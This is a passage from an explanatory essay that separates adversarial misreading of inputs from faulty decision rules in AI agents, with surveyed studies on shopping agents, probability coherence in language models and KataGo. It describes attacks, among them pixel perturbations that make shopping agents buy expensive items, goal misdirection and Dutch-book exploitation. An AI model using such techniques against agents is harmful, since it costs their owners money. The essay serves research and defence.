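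The result depends heavily on how the predictor works. If it forecasts the agent's actual action with a fixed accuracy, instead of knowing only the probabilities, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same kind of learner finds that taking one box pays more. That fits Casper's suggestion that agents become evidential when they learn only from what actually happened, and causal when they also learn what reward the other choice would have brought. The rewards can also reflect a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) examined agents whose overseer scores each action by its expected utility, and found that the agent's behavior matches the overseer's decision theory in some situations and the agent's own in others.

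These results concern small, artificial problems. Bell and colleagues left out methods that adjust the policy directly, and they expect most real tasks to depend only partly on the policy. Learners that evaluate whole policies might avoid this failure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses small problems of this type to test an agent that plans for the worst case.

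### Would a capable agent avoid exploitation?

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired an argument that such flaws should disappear as systems improve, but Bales finds a fault in each of its three premises. The premises are that an agent that violates one of the four axioms can fall victim to a money pump, that developers will put enormous effort into making their systems competent, and that losing money for nothing is incompetent. The conclusion is that highly capable systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximized expected utility.

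The argument first needs a money pump for every axiom, and nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk of C. That may be foolish, but the agent reduces its risk in return for the penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

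Bales also doubts that competent agents will always remove their inconsistencies. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as the professor does. Boards survive because an exploiter would have to know about the cycle and control the things being traded, and because fraud or threats are usually easier. Removing every inconsistency also takes training effort that a developer could put into something more useful, and no computer can calculate expected utility exactly once the agent describes the world in enough detail.

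The remaining premise, that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility would help to predict it, holds only if we also know something about what the agent wants. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. It may be going in a circle, or it may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Any behavior maximizes expected utility for some choice of utilities. Claims about weaknesses face the same problem, because we can't say that an agent has lost by its own standards without some independent idea of what it wants.

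A weaker claim still holds: competition and training push agents toward consistency, mostly in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. I expect Achilles heels to remain outside those situations.

 Pressure of that kind is weak exactly where a flaw rarely shows.

Even an agent that satisfied all four axioms could have some of the flaws on Casper's list. Evidential and causal agents both maximize expected utility, and Bales sets aside the dispute between them. Under the version of causal decision theory that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack, an agent with transitive preferences and coherent credences would still pay 20 cents on Monday to stop itself from making a purchase on Tuesday.

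## How do misread inputs and faulty decision rules differ?

In a paragraph on related work, Casper describes attacks that use inputs designed to make vision, language and reinforcement-learning systems fail, and then places Achilles heels, by contrast, "at the highly-abstract, decision-theoretic level". Casper does not argue for this contrast, but it needs an argument, because an offer of losing bets is also an input designed to cause a failure.

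### Two steps from input to action

Suppose an agent acts in two steps. A perception step f turns the input x into the situation the agent believes it is in, and a decision step d turns that situation into an action:

action = d(f(x)).

If s is the true situation, an adversarial example is an input x that the agent misreads, so that f(x) ≠ s. The decision rule d may still be sound, in which case the action would have been right if the agent's belief had been true. In a decision-theoretic weakness, f(x) = s, but d(s) is a bad choice by the agent's own standards. The odds an agent accepts are part of d, because the victim of a Dutch book has read the terms of every bet correctly.

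A classifier has almost no decision step because it just returns the label with the highest score, so work on image classifiers rarely needs to distinguish misread inputs from faulty decision rules. A reinforcement-learning agent both interprets observations and chooses actions, and an observation attack changes only the observations.

### A buying agent with two possible faults

A shop sells three coffee machines: a basic one for $20, one with a timer for $28, and one with a timer and a milk frother for $36. A buying agent reads the price tags through a camera.

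Suppose the agent's rule is to buy the cheapest machine, as its owner asked. The shopkeeper puts a sticker on the frother model's $36 tag that makes the camera read $16, so the agent buys that model. The rule is fine, and the purchase would have been correct if the machine had cost $16.

Now suppose the agent reads every tag correctly but follows a different rule. If two prices differ by less than $10, it ignores the difference and takes the machine with more features. Otherwise it takes the cheaper one. After the agent buys the basic machine, the shopkeeper offers to swap it for the timer model for $8. The agent accepts, then pays another $8 to swap the timer model for the frother model. Finally, the shopkeeper offers the basic machine and a $10 refund in exchange for the frother model. A $10 difference is large enough to count, so the agent accepts. It now has its original machine and $6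 less. The shopkeeper can repeat this cycle, called a money pump, even though the agent knows every price.

The owner can try two repairs. The first replaces the camera's reading with a correct price list. The second replaces the rule with a better one, which gives each machine a fixed dollar value and picks the machine whose value exceeds its price by the most.

| Fault | Correct price list | Better rule |
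|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the tag | Works: the agent buys the $20 machine | Fails: the agent still thinks the frother model costs $16 |
| Faulty rule | Fails: the agent already knew the prices | Works: the agent refuses at least one exchange |

The better rule works because no fixed values can justify all three exchanges. Accepting the two upgrades means the frother model is worth at least $16 more than the basic one, but giving it up for $10 means it is worth at most $10 more.

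An agent can have both faults, and then fixing only one is not enough. The two faults can also cancel out, so a correct action doesn't prove that the agent's perception and decision rule both work. *Do You See Me* (2025) reports a manual check of Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers to questions about pictures, which found visual perception errors in 29.0% of the responses with a correct final answer.

### Real shopping agents

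In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested an attack similar to the sticker, but on software agents. They built 200 simulated shopping scenarios, each with a cheap item and an expensive one, and gave the agents clear price limits. The attack changed each pixel value in the expensive item's photograph by at most 8/255, which moved the photograph's embedding closer to those of cheap goods. One agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, chose the expensive item in 4% of cases without an attack, 7% with random noise and 82% with the attack.

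They also gave the agent the page's underlying text, which normally includes the prices. The rate fell to 52% when the agent had both the text and the screenshot, and to 13% when it had only the text. The text-only agent couldn't react to the screenshot's pixels, so its 13% probably comes from ordinary mistakes. Since the rate was still 52% with both inputs, adding a correct description beside the altered input may not be enough, and a fair repair test has to remove the altered input. A separate price check before each purchase cut the rate to 12%, but it also lowered the agent's accuracy without an attack from 96% to 88%.

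Some attacks on web agents don't fit either step neatly. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) separates "illusioning", such as changing an item's apparent price or color, from "goal misdirection", such as making the agent leave a positive comment when the user asked for a negative one. Illusioning clearly attacks f. After goal misdirection, the agent may see the page correctly and choose well, but for the wrong goal.

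In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found a fault that correct product descriptions don't fix. Agents chose among eight products placed at random in two rows of four. All three models studied in detail favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 also preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. According to the researchers' fitted formula, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left one about 37% of the time and the bottom right one about 4% of the time.

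Strong position effects remained when the agents received product data as a plain list without pictures, and also when the prompt included an instruction to ignore position. Shops often put better products first, so some preference for the top of a list could be reasonable, but that doesn't explain why the models preferred different columns or why the instruction made so little difference.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents that received only page text also reacted far more strongly than people did to order, ratings, prices and persuasive labels. These changed people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, while effects on the 17 models reached more than 90 points. Much of this isn't evidence of a faulty rule, since a shopper should care about price and may have good reason to trust a recommendation. The clearest example of something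 that shouldn't matter is the order in which the agent views two products. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise separates coherence about economic content from indifference to irrelevant features of the menu.

### The two failures side by side

| | Misread input | Faulty decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | Pixels, words or objects that the agent perceives | The terms and order of the offers |
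| What shows the error | The true situation, often as people judge it | The agent's own preferences, often only across several choices |
| How attackers find it | They search with gradients or repeated queries | They work out which offers the rule will accept |
| Why it works on other agents | The agents learned similar features from similar data | The agents follow the same rule |
| How researchers measure it | Robust accuracy | Whether a sure loss exists, and how large it is |
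| What fixes it | Adversarial training or an independent source of information | A better rule or a commitment made in advance |
| Does the agent endorse its choice on reflection? | No, once it learns the facts | Often yes when choosing, though it might have preferred another rule beforehand |

An adversary can exploit a faulty decision rule without deceiving the agent. If the agent compares only two machines at a time, it would accept each of the three exchanges even if the shopkeeper gave it a written schedule of them. The sticker, however, stops working once the agent learns the real price and believes it.

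The difference also affects how well attacks transfer between systems. Qian and Kang's altered pictures worked on three commercial models in 35% to 41% of cases, probably because those models represent pictures somewhat like the surrogates do. The three exchanges work on every agent that follows the $10 rule, whatever its training data or design. No experiment is needed to show this, because the rule implies it. An agent with a different rule may be immune.

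The reflection row separates the two failures least clearly. If the owner shows the agent a receipt for $36, the agent can see by its own rule that it bought the wrong machine. Casper argues that an agent with a flawed decision theory can also often discover the flaw, by using the theory to decide whether to keep it. For example, an evidential agent that expects to face the smoking lesion problem would rewrite itself as a causal agent. But a causal agent that reaches Newcomb's problem without having rewritten itself takes both boxes and endorses that choice at the time. Philosophers dispute whether this is a mistake.

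### What robust accuracy and coherence leave out

Robust accuracy involves no bets, prices or preferences, so it can't reveal a flaw in how an agent uses the labels. If the agent with the $10 rule read every tag correctly under every possible attack, its robust accuracy would be 100%, but it would still lose $6 in each round of exchanges.

A coherence test, by contrast, can miss a misread input. If the sticker makes an agent certain that the frother model costs $16, the agent's credences can still be coherent, like those of the agent that expected no rain in a monsoon. Someone who knows the real price could sell the agent a 99-cent ticket that pays $1 if the machine costs less than $20. This isn't a Dutch book, because the ticket would have paid if the agent had been right about the price.

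Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, draw the same distinction, noting that a decision maker may hold inaccurate beliefs "in good faith". They asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked what to do. They then ran two tests:

- Once the stated probability is known, the chosen action should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. If it does, the model used something in its decision that it left out of its answer.
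- As the stated probability rises, the model should shift toward actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

Neither test requires the stated probability to be accurate. Each is easy to pass on its own. For example, a model that states random probabilities and takes random actions passes the first. Across four medical settings, the strongest models came close to acting on their stated beliefs. That is good evidence about how consistent their decisions are with their answers, but a model could do equally well after misreading every patient's record.

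### Does a network have a boundary between the two steps?

End-to-end training adjusts all of a network's weights together to turn inputs directly into actions, without building separate parts for f and d. We can divide the network however we like. We could call the whole network f and let d copy its output, or let f copy the input and call the whole network d. If the choice is arbitrary, "the fault is in f" describes only the division we chose.

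The repair tests avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to find the boundary inside the network. They replace the agent's original input with a correct description and check what happens to its action. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) did this with physics and geometry problems that a model had got wrong with the original diagram, replacing the diagram with a description written by a person. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61% of the problems it had got wrong, while LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7%. In geometry, the five models tested solved between 33% and 58%.

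A high recovery rate suggests that misreading the diagram was the main obstacle. But Jaiswal and colleagues count recognizing the principles in a diagram as perception, so a description may already contain some of the reasoning. The model might also have corrected some answers on a second try without the description. A low rate is even harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the model is bad at physics. Showing that the decision rule is at fault also requires replacing the rule and checking whether the failure disappears.

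In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used repairs to sort the errors of four vision-language models. Given a photograph of Tom Cruise and the question "What year was this actor born?", a model may fail to recognize him, or it may recognize him and still answer wrongly. To separate these cases, they asked the model whether the picture showed the right person and whether it showed any of three wrong ones, asking about each person separately. If the model recognized the person but got the original question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. They then trained small classifiers to predict the type of error from the model's internal values. Choosing the repair based on the predicted error raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points, although part of that gain is unsurprising because one repair supplies the missing fact.

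Their results also show that the repair test can label an error a misread input even when the model could read the picture. Some models recognized the person and had learned the fact, but could answer only when the question included the name, so a correct description repaired the failure. Earlier studies that Vo and colleagues cite suggest that the model recognizes the person too late in its calculations to look up the fact. The fault would then lie in passing information from one step to the next. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels record test results and don't prove that each error has a single cause.

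### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure both steps in one model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal values, and its preferences from the moves it made. They then split the expected loss from each move into two parts:

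belief–action gap = value of the best action given the beliefs − value of the chosen action

value of information = value if the agent could learn the true state first − value of the best action given the beliefs

All the values are averages over the agent's beliefs. Suppose the buying agent wants the cheapest machine and thinks there is a 75% chance that the frother model costs $16 and a 25% chance that it costs $36. Its expected price is $21, so the $20 machine is the better buy. If the agent could check the tag first, it would pay 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 20 = $17 on average, so the information is worth $3. Buying the frother model without checking adds a belief–action gap of $1, for a total expected loss of $4.

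When the model reasoned before moving, its average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs had become less precise. This suggests that belief and choice can change separately, as the two-step scheme requires. Okcu and colleagues describe three collisions in which the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly that the way was blocked when they asked it separately. The language models that played illegal chess moves had a similar fault, since their internal values usually contained enough information to reject the move.

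The measurements are rough, though. Before reasoning, the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. An agent can also have a small gap and still be wrong. If it is certain of a false price and buys accordingly, its gap is zero and information appears to be worth nothing to it.

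Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for the boundary between misread inputs and faulty decision rules using only models' behavior. They gave models cases with an unknown fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weak models.

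They also worded the same decision rule in three ways: act if the probability is above one third, treat missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or treat acting as a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three call for the same choices, but weaker models changed their threshold with the wording. The strongest model's threshold changed little. The objection that there is no boundary is therefore more convincing for weak models than for strong ones, at least for single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

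### Where the repair tests become unclear

Nobody has shown where belief turns into choice, even in a capable model. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to a model's written reasoning recommending its second-choice move, the model switched to that move every time when it was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure. Editing the model's internal values to favor a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. They tested only a few kinds of edit, so a better method might work. For now, researchers can apply the repairs to what a model reads and writes, but not reliably to a belief inside it.

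A single attack can also seem to affect both steps. Qian and Kang read the explanations that agents gave after successful attacks. In 45% of them, the agent acknowledged the high price but presented the item as good value, for example by calling a $499 product the basic option. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it confused the price with a neighboring item's. An agent that knows the price and buys anyway appears to have a faulty rule, but the altered picture caused the purchase, so the agent may have misread what kind of product it was looking at. The explanations can't show which error occurred, because an agent may make up a reason after the choice.

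Both failures come from inputs chosen to cause errors, so one could object that "adversarial inputs" covers both and the distinction is unnecessary. The shopkeeper's offers do reach the agent as input, and a program could search for losing bets just as it searches for harmful pixels. But the distinction helps a developer decide what to change, since they would have to improve the agent's vision to deal with the sticker and its decision rule to stop the exchanges.

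Some failures fall between the two categories. *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, a follow-up to Casper's paper, mentions the defeats of superhuman Go programs in support of the Achilles heel hypothesis. KataGo already receives the exact position of every stone, so giving it a correct description of the board wouldn't help. Neither would replacing its decision rule, which is to prefer moves that it expects to lead to a win. The error occurs between these steps, when KataGo works out what will happen to the ring. A description that included the fate of each group would repair the failure, but it would also contain conclusions that the agent is supposed to reach itself. If any such conclusion were allowed, "buy the $20 machine" would count as a description, and every fault would be a fault of perception. The test therefore needs to limit what the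 description may contain, for example to facts that an observer could read off the scene. Under that limit, KataGo's fault belongs to neither step.

Casper's own list also mixes the two kinds of failure. Casper describes Achilles heels as "delusions", and one of them is the belief that one is living in a simulation. A system persuaded that it wasn't in a simulation would behave differently without any change to its decision rule. By the repair test, its original belief is a mistaken view of the situation, even though nobody altered an input. Sleeping Beauty's bets fit Casper's contrast better, because she knows every fact about the experiment and a fuller description wouldn't prevent her from losing the $2.

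## Do language models show both kinds of failure, and can they be told apart?

Language models misread altered pictures and text, often reliably enough for an attacker to exploit. It is harder to show that a model understands a bet and still chooses badly, because a chat model owns no money and usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Researchers therefore collect the model's answers and check whether someone could use them to make a guaranteed profit.

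### GPT-4 and the paradoxes

In 2023 Casper put the dilemmas from the Achilles heel paper to GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. According to *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, it gave an exploitable answer to most of them. It gave the halfer answer to a version of Sleeping Beauty. It accepted the faulty argument for switching envelopes and wrongly stated that 24/100 = 6. It also chose to pay in "XOR blackmail", in which a perfectly reliable predictor tells the agent that either it will pay $100 or it has a harmful lesion, but not both. Paying can't remove a lesion, but a simple evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that it doesn't have one.

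Some of these failures took several attempts to produce. GPT-4 solved a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes twice before getting it wrong, and it took a handful of tries to get a wrong answer on the ordinary version. Anyone who keeps asking until the model fails will find faults even in a mostly sound system. GPT-4 also avoided the Löbian traps, but only because it couldn't follow the reasoning they depend on.

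A reader asked how Casper could tell whether GPT-4 had fallen for a dilemma or had only produced the most likely text. Casper replied, "I just went by what it said", and agreed that GPT-4 was probably better modeled as a predictor than as an agent. Another reader suggested testing the model in concrete scenarios where its text would be the action, such as controlling a robot. If the robot hands over the $100, its owner loses the money whether the model fell for the dilemma or only predicted text. Casper's trial didn't include such scenarios, so it is evidence of what GPT-4 would say about decision theory, but only weak evidence of a stable flaw in how it would act.

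In medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, the strongest models' decisions fitted the probabilities they had stated in separate conversations closely, though not perfectly, which partly answers the objection for newer models.

### Checking answers that nobody can grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) replaced the paradoxes with simple rules that any forecaster should obey. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The method therefore also works on systems better than any available judge.

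The table shows how often two early models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
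| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Both ways of computing the chance of "A and B" agree | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped with the rule it targeted but not with the others. If GPT-4 had been working from a single set of beliefs about the future, improving those beliefs should have improved the results in every row. Chance doesn't explain most of the violations either. Fluri and colleagues measured randomness by asking exactly the same question four times, and found that it accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies in the rewording test.

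They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no possible castling can't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 to 1, and its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling. Leela ran without randomness in these tests, so repeating them would produce the same inconsistencies.

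### A bookmaker's guaranteed profit

Each of these rules catches only one kind of contradiction. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested for every kind at once, using forecasts of stock returns. They showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale, z. They divided the possible values of z into four ranges, with borders at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

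By de Finetti's theorem, either the 14 answers fit together or a bookmaker can win for certain. The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked is

max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The stake on event i is bᵢ, which is negative for a bet against the event, and the sizes of all the stakes add up to at most one dollar.

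In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. A bookmaker can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each part from the model for a total of 26.11 cents, and sell it a third of a ticket on the whole range for 27.22 cents. If z falls in the range, the bookmaker collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount, and if it doesn't, no ticket pays. The bookmaker keeps 1.11 cents either way, a profit of about 0.011 per dollar staked.

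The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence. The smallest correction that makes the three answers coherent is to raise both parts by 0.0111 and lower the whole by 0.0111.

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers covering 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, gave all but 19,600 of them. For that model, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 and reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

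GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of 15 models, although it dates from August 2025 and the others included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199 made against it. A model that gave a 70% chance to an event and 70% to its opposite would lose about that much.

The models differed far less in accuracy. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, probably in part because nobody can predict tomorrow's return well. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

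Questions that link several events led to more contradictions. Adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed loss by another 0.0024 per dollar. Questions linking several days also increased it.

### Losing money over time

A model can also give answers that are consistent with each other at one time and still lose money when it later changes them. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest such loss. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and is about to see a barometer that it thinks is equally likely to read high or low. It will say 80% after a low reading and 60% after a high one, so its average future forecast is 70%, although its present forecast is 60%.

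A trader can buy a $1 ticket on rain from the model for 60 cents and sell it back after the reading, for a gain of 20 cents or nothing. A side bet of 10 cents on the barometer, at odds the model considers fair, turns this into a sure 10 cents. If D is the largest difference between the present forecast and the average future forecast for any event, the most that such trades can take for certain is

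D/(1 + D)

of the model's starting wealth, provided that no trade can cost it more than it has. Here D is 0.10, so the limit is about 9.1%.

Reason and colleagues tested statistical models and small neural networks, not chat models, though they cite Falck and colleagues' 2024 result that language models break the same condition when learning from examples in a prompt. They call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tabular data, was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets. On the classification datasets among them, it was at least ten times as incoherent as a method that was generally less accurate.

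### One conversation or several

A contradiction between two sessions could come from a stable fault or from chance, because a chat model may answer the same question differently each time. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), three models forecast real political, economic and social events. The researchers checked three rules, with ten sets of questions for each:

- Redescription: two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".
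- Set inclusion: a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass on a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.
- Normalization: an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and anyone else a 55% chance.

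When each question came in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini broke a rule in 3 of 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B in 1 of 30. Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy as a violation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so some of the violations in separate chats are probably noise.

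The stock forecasts are better evidence on this point. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, and averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent, so its contradictions were mostly stable. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one question, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

These results support Filbry and colleagues' explanation that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't draw on one shared set of beliefs across separate sessions. The good results within a chat are less impressive than they look, because a model that has just given 55% as its answer only has to subtract to get 45% for the opposite.

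Inconsistent answers across separate sessions can still add up to a loss, even if the sessions aren't one agent. Similarly, a betting shop loses money when its clerks quote different odds, even if each clerk is perfectly consistent.

Casper counts a weakness as an Achilles heel only if it is stable and does little harm in ordinary situations. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions meet both conditions as long as the questions keep the same wording and are asked separately, but they disappear when the questions are asked together. They also don't follow from any known principle. A bookmaker who knows that an agent uses causal decision theory can work out the losing bets in advance, but a bookmaker facing a language model has to ask it questions first and look for contradictions in the answers, much as an attacker searches for a harmful perturbation.

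### Odds that depend on the wording

Training to predict text may cause stable contradictions. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a training set in which half the text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it. Suppose 60% of the first group's text is formal, compared with 40% of the second group's. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 60% chance in a formal conversation and a 40% chance in an informal one. A trader can pay the model 40 cents in an informal conversation for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, then sell it back for 60 cents in a formal one. More data won't remove the contradiction, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

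Dragonevskiy looked for this effect in small models by asking the same questions in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers. Betting across the two formats earned an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 against a model with 1.5 billion weights, 0.021 against one with 3 billion and 0.064 against one with 7 billion. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, which it knew less well. Dragonevskiy added the comparison across formats because the planned test within single formats had found almost no incoherence. The comparison needs to be repeated on larger models.

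The evidence favors calling this a faulty rule rather than a misread input, though the classification is debatable. Both versions of the question were already correct, so there is no altered input to replace, and the fix is to change the link between wording and odds. One could still argue that the model misreads its situation. It treats the format as evidence, which is reasonable for predicting what an author would write next, but the person asking chose Russian or English freely, so the choice is not evidence about mountains.

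Training can weaken that link. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest model with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee by trading against it. Across formats, the average profit was 0.041, compared with 0.116 after ordinary fine-tuning. For claims paired with their negations, the typical profit was 0.0015, compared with 0.282. The model also answered slightly more factual questions correctly.

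An earlier version of the training that did not reward accurate probabilities failed in two of four runs. Some of the models' answers settled near 50% for everything, and others became extreme and no longer matched the facts, though both patterns are coherent. Similarly, the untrained 7-billion-weight model was nearly certain of most of its answers, right or wrong. A low incoherence score is therefore a good sign only if the model is also accurate.

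### When a cup of coffee changes the forecast

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent, some by up to a factor of ten. The most harmful were one expressing optimism and one giving the asker's gut feeling as a probability of around 70%. CatAttack's suggested answer similarly misled a reasoning model.

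The remark about 70% is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because the asker gives a 70% chance to whichever outcome the question is about, a sharp fall in the stock in one session and no sharp fall in the other. A forecaster who gave the asker's opinion any weight would raise both probabilities, and the answers would contradict each other without any error in reasoning.

The note about coffee is irrelevant to the question, and so is another note, which said that the asker's phone battery was at 70%. Both made the answers significantly less coherent. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the return will land in some range and a 70% chance that it won't, and the note about the battery raises only the first number, to 40%. The two probabilities now add up to 110%, so a bookmaker can make five cents per dollar staked.

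The evidence favors a faulty way of forming odds, which the note makes worse. The repair test seems to point to a misread input, since removing the note would bring the answers back to their usual level of coherence, but the note didn't misstate anything about the stock. A forecaster with one fixed set of probabilities would stay coherent whatever anyone said about coffee, and GPT-OSS-120B was somewhat incoherent even without the notes. A further test could ask the model whether the battery has anything to do with the stock. If it answers no but still changes its forecast, a mistaken belief isn't the problem.

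Listing how often past returns fell in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to start from those frequencies and then adjust made them much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the stock. These experiments covered only GPT-OSS-120B and stock returns, so other models may respond differently.

### Errors between reading and choosing

Some failures are errors of calculation, made after the model has read the input correctly and chosen a sound rule. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a puzzle about identifying an invented protein from test results, with every probability it needed. Gemini set up the problem correctly, recognized that there was no exact solution and chose a suitable simulation. It had no way to run the simulation but reported results from it anyway, giving one protein an 85% chance when the correct figure was 26%. When it could run code,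 it applied the same rule of inference to the same question, wrote the simulation and arrived at 27%.

Leela's contradictory scores are probably of this kind too, since the engine receives the exact position of every piece. KataGo also receives the exact position of every stone, but it is still unclear whether its network fails to recognize the ring of stones as one group or recognizes the group and misjudges whether it is safe.

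Some evidence suggests a failure of perception. In some games that the adversary lost, the ring was one stone short of closing, and the Go expert working with Wang and colleagues thought KataGo's network probably treated it as closed anyway. Tseng and colleagues found that what KataGo learned from one form of the ring carried over poorly to others. That would make sense if the network recognizes particular shapes instead of counting the empty points a group has left.

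Extra search helps locate the fault. 500,000 visits were enough for KataGo to find a good move in five of six positions where the decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture. At that distance, the search can reach the capture itself. In five harder positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so searching more of them doesn't help much if the network misjudges them all in the same way. The fault therefore lies in the network's judgment and not only in too little search.

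Wang and colleagues found changes in layer 26 that suggest the network detects whether the ring is closed. This slightly favors the second explanation, that the network detects the ring but evaluates its safety incorrectly. However, the changes don't show what the affected values represent.

Researchers could test which kind of failure KataGo has by training a decoder to read, from the network's internal values, which stones are connected and how many adjacent empty points the group has left. If the decoder gets these right while KataGo still predicts a win, the network represents the position correctly but evaluates it wrongly. If the decoder fails on ring-shaped groups but works on others, the failure is more likely one of perception.

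A decoder can also detect information the network never uses, as probably happened with the language models that played illegal chess moves. In the second experiment, researchers would therefore copy the layer 26 values from a position with a broken ring into one with a closed ring and check whether KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning changes. Neither result would make KataGo's defeats good evidence of a decision-theoretic weakness, because its rule for choosing moves is sound.
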